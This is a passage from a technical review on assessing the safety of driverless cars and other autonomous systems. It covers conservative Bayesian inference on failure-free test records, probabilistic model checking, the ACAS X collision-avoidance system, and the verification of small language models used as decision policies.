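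The record therefore gives strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 human rate, we would expect about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles, and a fleet no safer than people would have none slightly more than 5% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of the usual 95% confidence standard, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports a 95% reduction in deaths and serious injuries combined, which is encouraging, but serious injuries are far more common than deaths and probably largely determine that figure. The right human rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock's rate includes motorcyclists, for example, and leaving them out would lower the rate and increase the required distance.

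The formula also assumes that p is constant, but Waymo's miles come from several years, five metropolitan areas and several software versions. In July 2026 the company was testing its sixth-generation system in a new car model and preparing to open in four more cities. Suppose the latest version has driven 20 million miles without a death. Those miles alone support only the claim that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, an analyst needs an argument that the older versions' miles are also evidence about the new one.

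### Adding what the assessor already knows

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine a test record with other evidence. The usual method describes the unknown failure probability X by a Beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1). After k failures in n trials, Beta-Bernoulli updating adds the counts of failures and successes to the parameters, so the prior Beta(α, β) becomes the posterior Beta(α + k, β + n − k). Setting α = β = 1 treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing. The posterior mean is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), the estimate used in the previous section to fill in a network's tables. Under the same prior, after n trials without a failure, the probability that the next m also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m = n and n is large, this is about one half, which gives Littlewood and Strigini's even odds.

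When no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. The uniform prior requires 275 million miles for Kalra and Paddock's claim, just as the classical formula does. The Jeffreys prior (α = β = ½), another common choice for people who want to assume little, requires about 176 million. The shape can matter far more than that. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a failure probability is at most 0.00001 and represents this belief by a Beta distribution with α = 1. The probability that the failure probability exceeds 0.0001 is then only one in ten billion. The assessor would be practically certain that it is below 0.0001 before running a single trial, purely because a Beta distribution was a convenient way to represent the original belief.

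Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) in 2011. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that X is at most ε", instead of choosing a full prior distribution. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the CBI result is the lowest posterior confidence in the claim under any of them.

Suppose the claim is that X is no higher than b, where b is larger than ε, and the system has completed n trials without a failure. The worst prior places the 90% exactly at ε, because among the values up to ε this is the one that makes a failure-free run least probable. It places the other 10% just above b. There the claim is false, but a long failure-free run is still as likely as it can be for a system that bad. Writing θ for the prior confidence, the posterior confidence in the claim is

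θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

and setting this to 0.95 gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.00001 and b = 0.0001, the logarithm is 0.747 and n is about 8,300. The classical formula requires about 30,000 trials for the same claim. Other levels of prior confidence give the following results.

| Prior confidence that X is at most 0.00001 | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence that X is below 0.0001 |
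|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires more trials than the classical method when prior confidence is below about 56%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern for driverless cars. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles. With this kind of prior, no amount of driving can show that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the prior doesn't rule out a death rate of exactly one-hundredth of a human driver's.

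### Where the 90% could come from

The saving of more than 20,000 trials depends entirely on the prior, which an assessor has to justify with evidence other than testing. By the classical formula, showing with 90% confidence that X is at most 0.00001 would take about 230,000 failure-free trials, many more than the 30,000 needed to establish the original claim.

Zhao and colleagues suggest seeking evidence in the parts of a system that do not learn. A driverless car may have a simple safety channel that stops it when the main software malfunctions, and engineers can verify such a channel by conventional methods. An assessor would then ask what fraction of similar channels, after similar verification, proved free of dangerous faults in long service. Failure-free simulation could add confidence if the simulator is realistic.

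This argument is reasonable for a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which does one simple thing and resembles earlier systems with decades of records. It is weaker for a car, because a channel that relies on the same camera as the main software may miss the same pedestrian. Learned components also lack a long line of predecessors with known failure rates. Assessors can use formal methods to elicit expert judgements, as the US nuclear risk study NUREG-1150 did, but these methods make the judgements traceable, but not necessarily correct. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the prior confidence matters. In the table above, lowering it from 90% to 80% doubles the required number of trials.

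### After the first failure

Once a system has failed, the details in its operating record become important. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a driverless car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Many logs record only that it failed, not in which way, and an analyst might expect the caution of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to make up for the missing detail.

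In one example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per check. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, recording failure types in the log doesn't change the results. The monitor then fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct checks, which lowers the assessor's confidence below 95%. If the log omits the failure type, the assessor calculates that roughly 10¹⁰ more correct checks will bring it back to 95%. If the log gives the type, and the assessor has evidence that each of the two kinds of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, the assessor needs about 10¹³ more, a thousand times as many. If the evidence only sets a minimum for the two kinds combined, no number of correct checks is enough.

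Suppose the failure was a missed danger. The assessor's evidence is compatible with a good monitor whose few mistakes are nearly all needless interventions. Such a monitor would miss a danger with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵ per check, so one miss is strong evidence against it. If the evidence also allows a good monitor that never misses a danger, a single miss rules that monitor out, and later successes cannot reverse that. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred cannot draw these conclusions, because a good monitor may fail in one way or another with a probability of up to 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per check.

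These illustrative targets are extreme. At ten checks a second, 1,000 cars running day and night would need about three years for the first 9 × 10¹¹ checks and another 32 years for the 10¹³ after the failure. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor with an incomplete log calculate the result for every possible split of the failures between the two types and use the lowest result. This advice also applies to easier targets.

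Better logs would avoid the problem, but failures are hard to label. When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, later sensor data usually show whether that was right. When it intervenes, it changes what happens next, so a safe stop does not prove that stopping was necessary. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, and Salako and Muhammad do not model the errors this can introduce.

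### Doubts about independence

All these calculations treat the trials as independent, but failures can cluster. A camera may fail repeatedly in fog, for example, and a program that corrupts its own memory may go on failing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds to the model the probability λ that a trial fails given that the previous one failed. If λ equals the overall failure probability, the trials are independent, and if it is higher, failures cluster. The assessor states how much they doubt independence, and CBI again uses the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

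This result changes the example of the 8,300 trials if the assessor allows a 1% chance that failures cluster. The worst prior assigns this 1% to a system that either fails every time or never fails, with a probability of one in 10,000 that it is the failing kind. A run without failures is almost no evidence against such a system, however long the run becomes. Reaching 95% confidence now takes about 10,100 trials. Confidence peaks at about 98% after about 44,000 trials, then falls below 95% again after about 156,000, even if no failure has occurred.

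A very long run without failures can lower an assessor's confidence in a system. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials would probably have failed by then, so another explanation becomes more likely. For example, the test cases might have been too easy, or the equipment for detecting failures might have been broken. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor has grounds for believing that the system may have no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider this possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a car that relies on machine learning.

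Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in confidence in a model with two types of failure, where the claim was at most one failure in 100 checks and the engineers' target was one in 10,000. The model with independent trials always gave the highest confidence, while in every model that allowed for doubt about independence, confidence in the claim eventually fell to zero. If the doubt was small and the prior confidence high, the results stayed close to those for independent trials for a long time. An assessor can therefore use the simple formula for moderately long runs, after checking where its results begin to differ from those of a model that allows for doubt. More data will not help if the model leaves out dependence.

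### One rate for many conditions

A detector's failure rate varies with the conditions, so even independent trials may not be alike. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a component's operating conditions into situations, such as "rain, high wind, night", and keeping a separate record for each.

CUBICS expresses each record as an opinion in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that shows lack of evidence explicitly. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate, the probability an assessor would assume without any evidence. After r successes and s failures,

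belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

and the expected probability of success is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of one half, this is the same as Beta-Bernoulli updating from a uniform prior. The notation adds no new evidence, but an engineer can see at once which numbers have little behind them.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv12, a neural network that detects objects in images, using driving scenes from the large BDD100K collection. They measured recall, the share of the people in the images that the network detected. It detected 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its overall recall was 0.653, with almost no uncertainty because the sample was so large. Results varied more across the separate records.

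| Condition | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the network found 5 of 22 people. With so small a sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, but even 44% is well below the overall recall. The 22 people may also come from only a few images, in which case they amount to fewer than 22 independent trials. An engineer could collect more images of fog or keep the car off the road in those conditions. CUBICS can also combine the records into one overall opinion, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, the combined recall was again 0.653, but its uncertainty was about 21 times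 that of the simple pooled figure because it accounted for the small samples in some situations and for doubt about how common each situation is.

A car in operation may not be able to identify its conditions with certainty. If it assigns 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather, CUBICS counts a missed person as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. To test the effect of misidentified conditions, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and for fog at dawn. The snow record, which held plenty of data, changed moderately, while the fog record rose visibly even after small transfers. The order of the conditions from best to worst stayed the same at realistic error rates, and the researchers conclude that these mistakes mainly blur the differences between conditions without producing false confidence.

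That conclusion looks too reassuring for rare conditions. If 1% of the clear-day results were mislabeled as fog, they would outnumber the real fog results by almost two to one. The formulas above would then give an expected recall in fog of 0.51 instead of 0.25, with an uncertainty of 0.03 instead of 0.083. A few wrong labels therefore do the most damage in the conditions where an engineer most needs a separate record.

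Recall also differs from a hazard rate. It counts every person in every image equally, including someone half hidden at the far end of a street, whereas a miss matters most when the person is near and in the car's path. To estimate a collision rate from recall, an analyst would need to know how often people step in front of the car in each condition, whether the network finds them in later images, and what the rest of the car does if the network doesn't. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work. Each new condition also multiplies the number of records, as it does the rows of a Bayesian network's tables, and most records would be nearly empty.

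### Releasing in stages and updating the software

If only large-scale operation can show that a system is safe, somebody has to permit that operation before anyone has shown that it is safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the choice regulators face. Driverless cars may improve faster once they are on the road and so save more lives overall, but a bad crash by an immature system could turn the public against the whole industry.

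An operator can start with a few cars and add more as the record of safe operation grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini called a version of this "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (2022). At each stage, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate the lowest probability, given the evidence so far, that the system will run without failure for a limited period ahead. The operator keeps the first period short to limit exposure, and successful operation then justifies a longer one.

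This claim concerns future trials rather than the failure rate, so it has a different worst prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst prior from one claim for another will get overly optimistic results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for claims about future operation. For the assessor with 90% prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.00001, its formula gives a probability of at least 89% that the first 1,000 trials will pass without a failure. After 1,000 successes, the lower bound for the next 1,000 trials is 96%, and after 8,300 it is 98.6%. Early success therefore supports gradual growth but not a sudden jump in scale. If the operator expanded the fleet after those 8,300 successes and planned 10,000 trials for the next stage, the bound would be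 only 88%.

The first stage still depends almost entirely on the prior. The scheme also assumes that the system stays the same between stages, but developers often update learned components. A strict assessor would reset the mile count to zero after every update, so no version would accumulate enough miles.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's driving record an assessor can count towards the new version. They assume that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

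The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles a new version would need if it started from scratch, because the lower figure assumes 90% prior confidence that the new version itself meets the engineers' target. The carry-over calculation assumes only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. Adding more safe miles for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one. A very long safe record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which under the worst prior makes it more likely that the new one is not as good. The same mathematics applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

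An assessor would need strong evidence to be 99% confident that retraining has done no harm, since a retrained network may improve on average and still lose an ability it used to have. Developers often point to a falling rate of disengagements, which occur when a car hands control back to a human supervisor or the supervisor takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider this rate useful for planning tests but a poor measure of safety. Supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and as the car improves they may come to trust it too much and intervene less. The rate may also fall over many updates even though one of them made the car more dangerous. If that was the latest update, a forecast based on the trend will not reflect the added danger until the car fails.

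## How can an agent's behaviour be verified in an uncertain world?

Probabilistic model checking uses a model of a system and its surroundings to calculate how likely an accident is under every decision the system could make. An operating record covers only the decisions the system made in the conditions it met. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers, spacecraft and mobile robots.

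### From a model to a probability

The analyst first writes the situation as an MDP. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian, and the model has three states: "approach", "safe" and "collision". In "approach", the car can keep its speed or slow down, and the outcomes of each action have the following invented probabilities.

| Action in "approach" | Safe | Still approaching | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
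| Keep speed | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Slow down | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

Once the car reaches "safe" or "collision", it stays there.

The analyst then states the required property in a formal language, usually probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). This logic combines statements about time with limits on probability. Its operators include F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The formula

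P≤0.002 [F collision]

means that the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.002. One formula can contain another. For example, P≥0.99 [G P≥0.999 [F stopped]] means that, with probability at least 0.99, the car always remains in states from which it will eventually stop with probability at least 0.999.

A program known as a model checker does the calculation. Let x(s) be the lowest collision probability that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in "collision" and 0 in "safe". In every other state it satisfies the Bellman equation

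x(s) = minₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × x(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest collision probability under any policy. If several sets of values satisfy the equations, the smallest is the correct one.

For a car that always slows down, the equation is x = 0.001 + 0.099x, so x = 0.001/0.901, or about 0.0011, which is the minimum. For a car that keeps its speed, x is 0.02, which is the maximum. Larger models have one equation per state, and value iteration is a common way to solve them. The program starts with x = 0 everywhere except in "collision" and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. In the example, the minimum goes from 0 to 0.001, then 0.001099, then 0.0011088, and soon stops changing. After n rounds, the value is the lowest risk of a collision within n steps.

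If the maximum were below the limit of 0.002, the car would meet the requirement whatever its software did, so the engineers would not need to analyse it. If the minimum were above the limit, no software could meet the requirement, and the engineers would have to change something else, such as the brakes or the speed at which the car enters the street. Here the limit lies between the two, so whether the car meets the requirement depends on the policy.

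Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices, so the minimum and maximum probabilities are equal. A car that slows down once and then keeps its speed has a collision probability of 0.001 + 0.099 × 0.02, or about 0.0030, which is too high. Following that policy requires remembering what the car has already done. The policy that minimises the probability of ever colliding doesn't require memory, but if there is a deadline, the best action may depend on how much time is left.

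Finding one policy that satisfies a complicated formula is harder. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, point out that ordinary model checking may use a different policy for each probability operator in a nested formula, whereas a real controller has to satisfy all of them with the same policy. Even if the controller has no memory and always takes the same action in a given state, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every input.

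PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states, and the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. With that strategy, the players pick all the cherries with probability 0.77, although a strategy aimed at cherries would reach 0.91. Similarly, the car policy with the lowest risk of hitting a pedestrian may do poorly on ghost braking, so an analyst has to check each hazard separately or set limits on several at once.

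Model checkers also make numerical errors. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting of the model checker Storm from 0.000001 to 0.1, it returned a winning probability of 0.58 instead of 0.63. Precision matters most when the probability of failure is very low, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the more accurate methods take more computation.

### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

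The collision probability of 0.001 has to come from somewhere, perhaps from a test track or a simulator, and the evidence may allow a higher value. An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a range. The model checker then assumes that, within those ranges, the probabilities take whichever values are worst for the policy:

x(s) = minₐ max Σ T(s′ | s, a) × x(s′)

where the maximum runs over all the transition probabilities that the ranges allow.

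Suppose the collision entry for slowing down may be as high as 0.003, with the extra 0.002 taken from the probability of safety. The bound for a car that always slows down is then 0.003/0.901, or about 0.0033, three times the earlier figure. The requirement of 0.002 is no longer guaranteed to hold, although the car and its policy are the same.

Volk and colleagues tried this on the board game by letting each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The best guaranteed probability of winning fell from 0.63 to 0.43, while the probability of winning with the most favourable die rose to 0.80. They found that this small change to the die affected the result far more than the players' strategy did. An engineer who gets a similar result for a car should probably focus on measuring transition probabilities rather than improving the policy.

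If the ranges come from statistics, some may be wrong. In a model with 1,000 estimated probabilities, each with a 95% confidence interval, on average about 50 of the intervals will not contain the true value. A simple and cautious way to have 95% confidence that all 1,000 intervals are right is to compute each at 99.995%, which makes them much wider.

### Adding a camera that makes mistakes

So far the car has detected the pedestrian without error. In practice it uses a neural network for detection, which is much too large to include in the model pixel by pixel. Analysts therefore replace the network with a perception abstraction, a table of measured error rates that gives the probability of each output for each true state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a framework of this kind, which its developers applied to mobile robots and to a system that monitors driver attention in partly automated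 cars.

Suppose the car slows down only when its camera reports the pedestrian, and the camera misses the pedestrian 7% of the time at each step. The collision probability then satisfies

x = 0.07 × 0.02 + 0.93 × (0.001 + 0.099x)

which gives about 0.0026, more than twice the risk with perfect perception. Error rates can also be ranges. In the previous section, 22 people in fog were enough to place a detector's recall only somewhere between 10% and 44%. With those limits, the collision probability in fog is between 0.012 and 0.018. Even the better figure is six times the requirement, so the analyst can rule out driving in fog without collecting more data.

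This calculation treats the camera's errors at successive steps as independent, but they aren't if the pedestrian wears a reflective jacket. Suppose a car collides only if its camera misses a pedestrian three times in a row. If the camera misses 7% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability of three misses is 0.07³, or about 0.0003. Now suppose the camera fails with probability 0.8 after a miss and 0.015 after a detection. It still misses 7% of the time overall, so a test on single images would show no difference. But the probability of three misses is 0.07 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.045, 130 times as high.

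The analyst can fix the model by adding the last camera result to the state, so that the error rate can depend on it. This doubles the number of states and requires image sequences as test data. The change may still not be enough if the cause of the errors, such as a jacket, persists over several images. The problem isn't limited to neural networks. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that when an aircraft estimates another's direction from its radio signals, the errors are correlated in time.

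The camera's error rates may also depend on the car's policy. If engineers measured them while the car was driving slowly, and the finished car drives faster, the camera will see people from different distances and with more motion blur. The table would then give error rates for conditions different from those in which the finished car uses its camera.

### Hidden states and very large models

A POMDP describes a car with imperfect sensors more faithfully than an MDP, but it is much harder to analyse. The general verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given set of states with more than a given probability. A policy may depend on the entire history of observations, which can be arbitrarily long. An analyst can rewrite the problem as an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs, but there are usually infinitely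 many beliefs.

This result concerns the search over all policies. Once engineers have built a finite-memory controller, they can combine it with a finite POMDP to get a finite Markov chain, which a model checker can handle. For the best possible policy, Storm computes upper and lower bounds by exploring part of the space of beliefs. In one version of the board game, another player secretly removes some fruit before the start. Volk and colleagues found that players would win with probability 0.666 if they could see the trees and 0.660 if they could not. The bounds were tight in this case, but the calculation took significantly longer. An analyst who computes a car's minimum collision risk as though the car could observe everything may underestimate the risk, because the real car may be unable to achieve that minimum.

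Even without hidden states, models grow quickly as quantities are added. Six quantities with 20 values each give 64 million states, and a seventh raises the number to 1.28 billion. Because of this growth, known as state explosion, the planner for parked cars in the first section needed about 1.5 million states for a single pedestrian.

Model checkers exploit regularity to make large models more manageable. Storm can store the board game's 44,954 transitions as a graph with 946 nodes, and it can merge states that behave identically, which shrinks the model by 95%. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers verified Bluetooth's device-discovery procedure on models with more than 10 billion states. A busy street is much less regular than a communication protocol, which repeats the same few steps. If the model is still too large, analysts can estimate the probability from many simulated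 runs, but the result is not exact, and estimating the probability of a rare accident takes very many runs.

### Collision avoidance in the air

The best-documented safety system computed from an MDP is for aircraft. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and assumes that the pilot will respond to an instruction after five seconds. According to simulation studies that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduces the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots comply.

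TCAS can fail when people do not behave as its rules assume. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. TCAS also produced more needless alerts as traffic grew, and engineers found it hard to predict how changing one rule would affect the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore supported the development of a successor, ACAS X.

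The designers of ACAS X formulated an MDP and used a computer to derive the rules from it. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. This last quantity stands in for all horizontal motion, which keeps the number of states manageable. The other aircraft's acceleration and the pilot's delay in responding are random. The model has a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. A program works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the value of every action in every state in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current state and picks the action with the highest value.

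The resulting policy has features that a human designer might not have included. If both aircraft are in level flight at almost the same altitude and there is still time, ACAS X waits, because it is not yet clear which will end up higher. If a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can prevent it, the optimal action is to issue no instruction, since an alert carries a penalty and would achieve nothing.

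ACAS X allows for sensor errors by averaging the table's values over its belief about the current state. Like the planner for parked cars, it computes those values as if the state would be fully visible from the next step on. Its designers also added penalties outside the MDP, for example to prevent instructions to descend near the ground. The table is therefore optimal for a simplified problem, and ACAS X does not exactly follow the policy that the MDP produced, so the complete system needed separate checks.

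Much of the checking used simulation. Researchers used nine months of radar data, covering much of the continental United States, to model how aircraft behave near each other. One Bayesian network generates the starting positions and speeds, and a dynamic Bayesian network generates what happens next. These models are more detailed than the random accelerations in the MDP and come from real flights, so they provide a partly independent test. The main measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X improved on TCAS by reversing its own instructions less often and causing fewer encounters in which the aircraft cross in altitude. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

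In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) sought a proof that covered every encounter, because simulation samples only some. The table divides the possible states into 29,212,664 regions, too many to analyse directly, so they worked out a safe region for each instruction, made up of the positions and speeds from which no near collision can happen if the pilot obeys. They proved this with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and then compared the safe regions with the table's recommendations.

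Jeannin and colleagues found cases in which ACAS X gave an instruction outside its safe region, so a pilot could obey it and still come too close to the other aircraft. The table was not necessarily wrong in these cases, because the proof counts every response that the instruction permits, however unlikely, while the MDP weighs responses by their probability and allows a little risk to avoid needless alerts. An instruction may also be acceptable if a later one can still correct it, and they extended their method to test for that. Engineers then had specific situations to examine, which an average collision probability could not have identified.

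The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, that the two aircraft fly in straight lines as seen from above, and that the pilot responds within a set time and with a minimum acceleration. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes the first two assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

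Other researchers applied probabilistic model checking to ACAS X. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) that off-the-shelf tools did not meet the needs of the analysis. Genin, Schmidt and colleagues used the method in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) to evaluate both safety and operational suitability, which includes how often the system disturbs pilots. Existing validation methods represented sensor noise and differences between pilots only to a limited extent, so Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues built a simulation that varies both.

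### Language models as policies

A language model can serve as a policy if software describes each state to it in words and converts its reply into an action. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that verifies such policies. Starting from the initial state, the tool sends the language model a description, reads an action from the reply, and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none remain, then passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. Because the tool uses only the replies, it works for any kind of language model.

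Gross and colleagues tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, a taxi on a grid must reach a filling station before it runs out of fuel. In the second, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares with four holes, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the third, a share trader must avoid going bankrupt. For comparison, they also verified policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The table gives the probability of failure in each task.

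| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion) | 0 | 0.98 | No result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n (4 billion) | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Its Markov chain has only four states and ten transitions, which is exactly what results if the model always outputs "up" and the agent slides back and forth along the top row. Such an agent never falls into the water, but it never reaches the goal either. To rule out such policies, an analyst would need a second formula requiring the agent to reach the goal with some minimum probability.

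The taxi results are hard to compare with the baseline. The prompt mentioned only the filling station, whereas the policy trained by reinforcement learning also had to deliver passengers and could reach 252 states instead of 11 or fewer. In two cases DeepSeek's reply contained no valid action, so the software used a default. The zero in the table therefore applies to the combination of prompt, language model and conversion software, and changing any of them would require a new verification.

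Today's leading models are far more capable and would probably do much better on a frozen lake of 16 squares. The method would still be slow, since it needs at least one reply per state. DeepSeek, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours for the lake's 17 states. The policies also had no memory, and Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that each prompt produced the same reply every time. A language-model agent in ordinary use has a growing record of messages and results, all of which is part of the state. If each step can have ten results, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps.

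Few researchers seem to be working on this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe plans for language-model agents. Thirteen use temporal logic, but only one uses a probabilistic method such as Markov chains or MDPs. The review omits the work of Gross and colleagues, so the true number of probabilistic studies is somewhat higher. Several of the other studies concern monitors that block unsafe actions while the agent runs, which avoids having to explore every state in advance.

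### What a verified probability guarantees

Suppose a model checker verifies that a car reaches a state labelled "collision" with probability at most 0.001. Apart from numerical error, this bound holds for any car that starts in the model's initial state, follows the stated policy and moves between states with the stated probabilities. If the model is an interval MDP, the bound holds for every set of probabilities within the stated ranges. The result doesn't cover anything that the model's states cannot represent.

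Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over many steps. If, at every step, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true one, the true collision probability over n steps can differ from the calculated one by up to nε. A planner that makes five decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in a little over three minutes. With an error of only 0.00001 per step, the true collision probability could then be as high as 0.011 when the verified one is 0.001. This is a worst case, since errors in different states may partly cancel, but it shows how accurate a model must be to support a strict limit over a long journey.

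The models a system learns from experience are least accurate where it has been least often. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor. It discovers a shortcut, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklift trucks that drive there. A model checker would confirm the prediction. Delgrange proposes that the verifier should track how well the data support each part of the model and treat a route like this as uncertified. So far this is a research agenda, and existing estimates of a learned model's error tend to be very conservative or to assume that the robot has already explored everywhere.

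The formula can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. People make such mistakes too. The formula P≤0.002 [F collision] also holds for a car that never leaves the garage, and if the analyst's label for "collision" omits cyclists, a car that hits cyclists may still satisfy it.

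## How can rare failures be found?

A simulator can run a car's complete software, which is usually far too large for a model checker, but nearly all simulated drives are uneventful. If a failure has a one-in-a-million probability per run, a tester who completes a million runs still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Measuring the probability takes far more runs. In plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the failure probability. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* gives N as 10 billion for a relative error of 1% when p is one in a million. Testers therefore steer the simulation towards failures, and the conclusions they can draw depend on how they steer it.

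### What a search can deliver

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks whose results people often confuse: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

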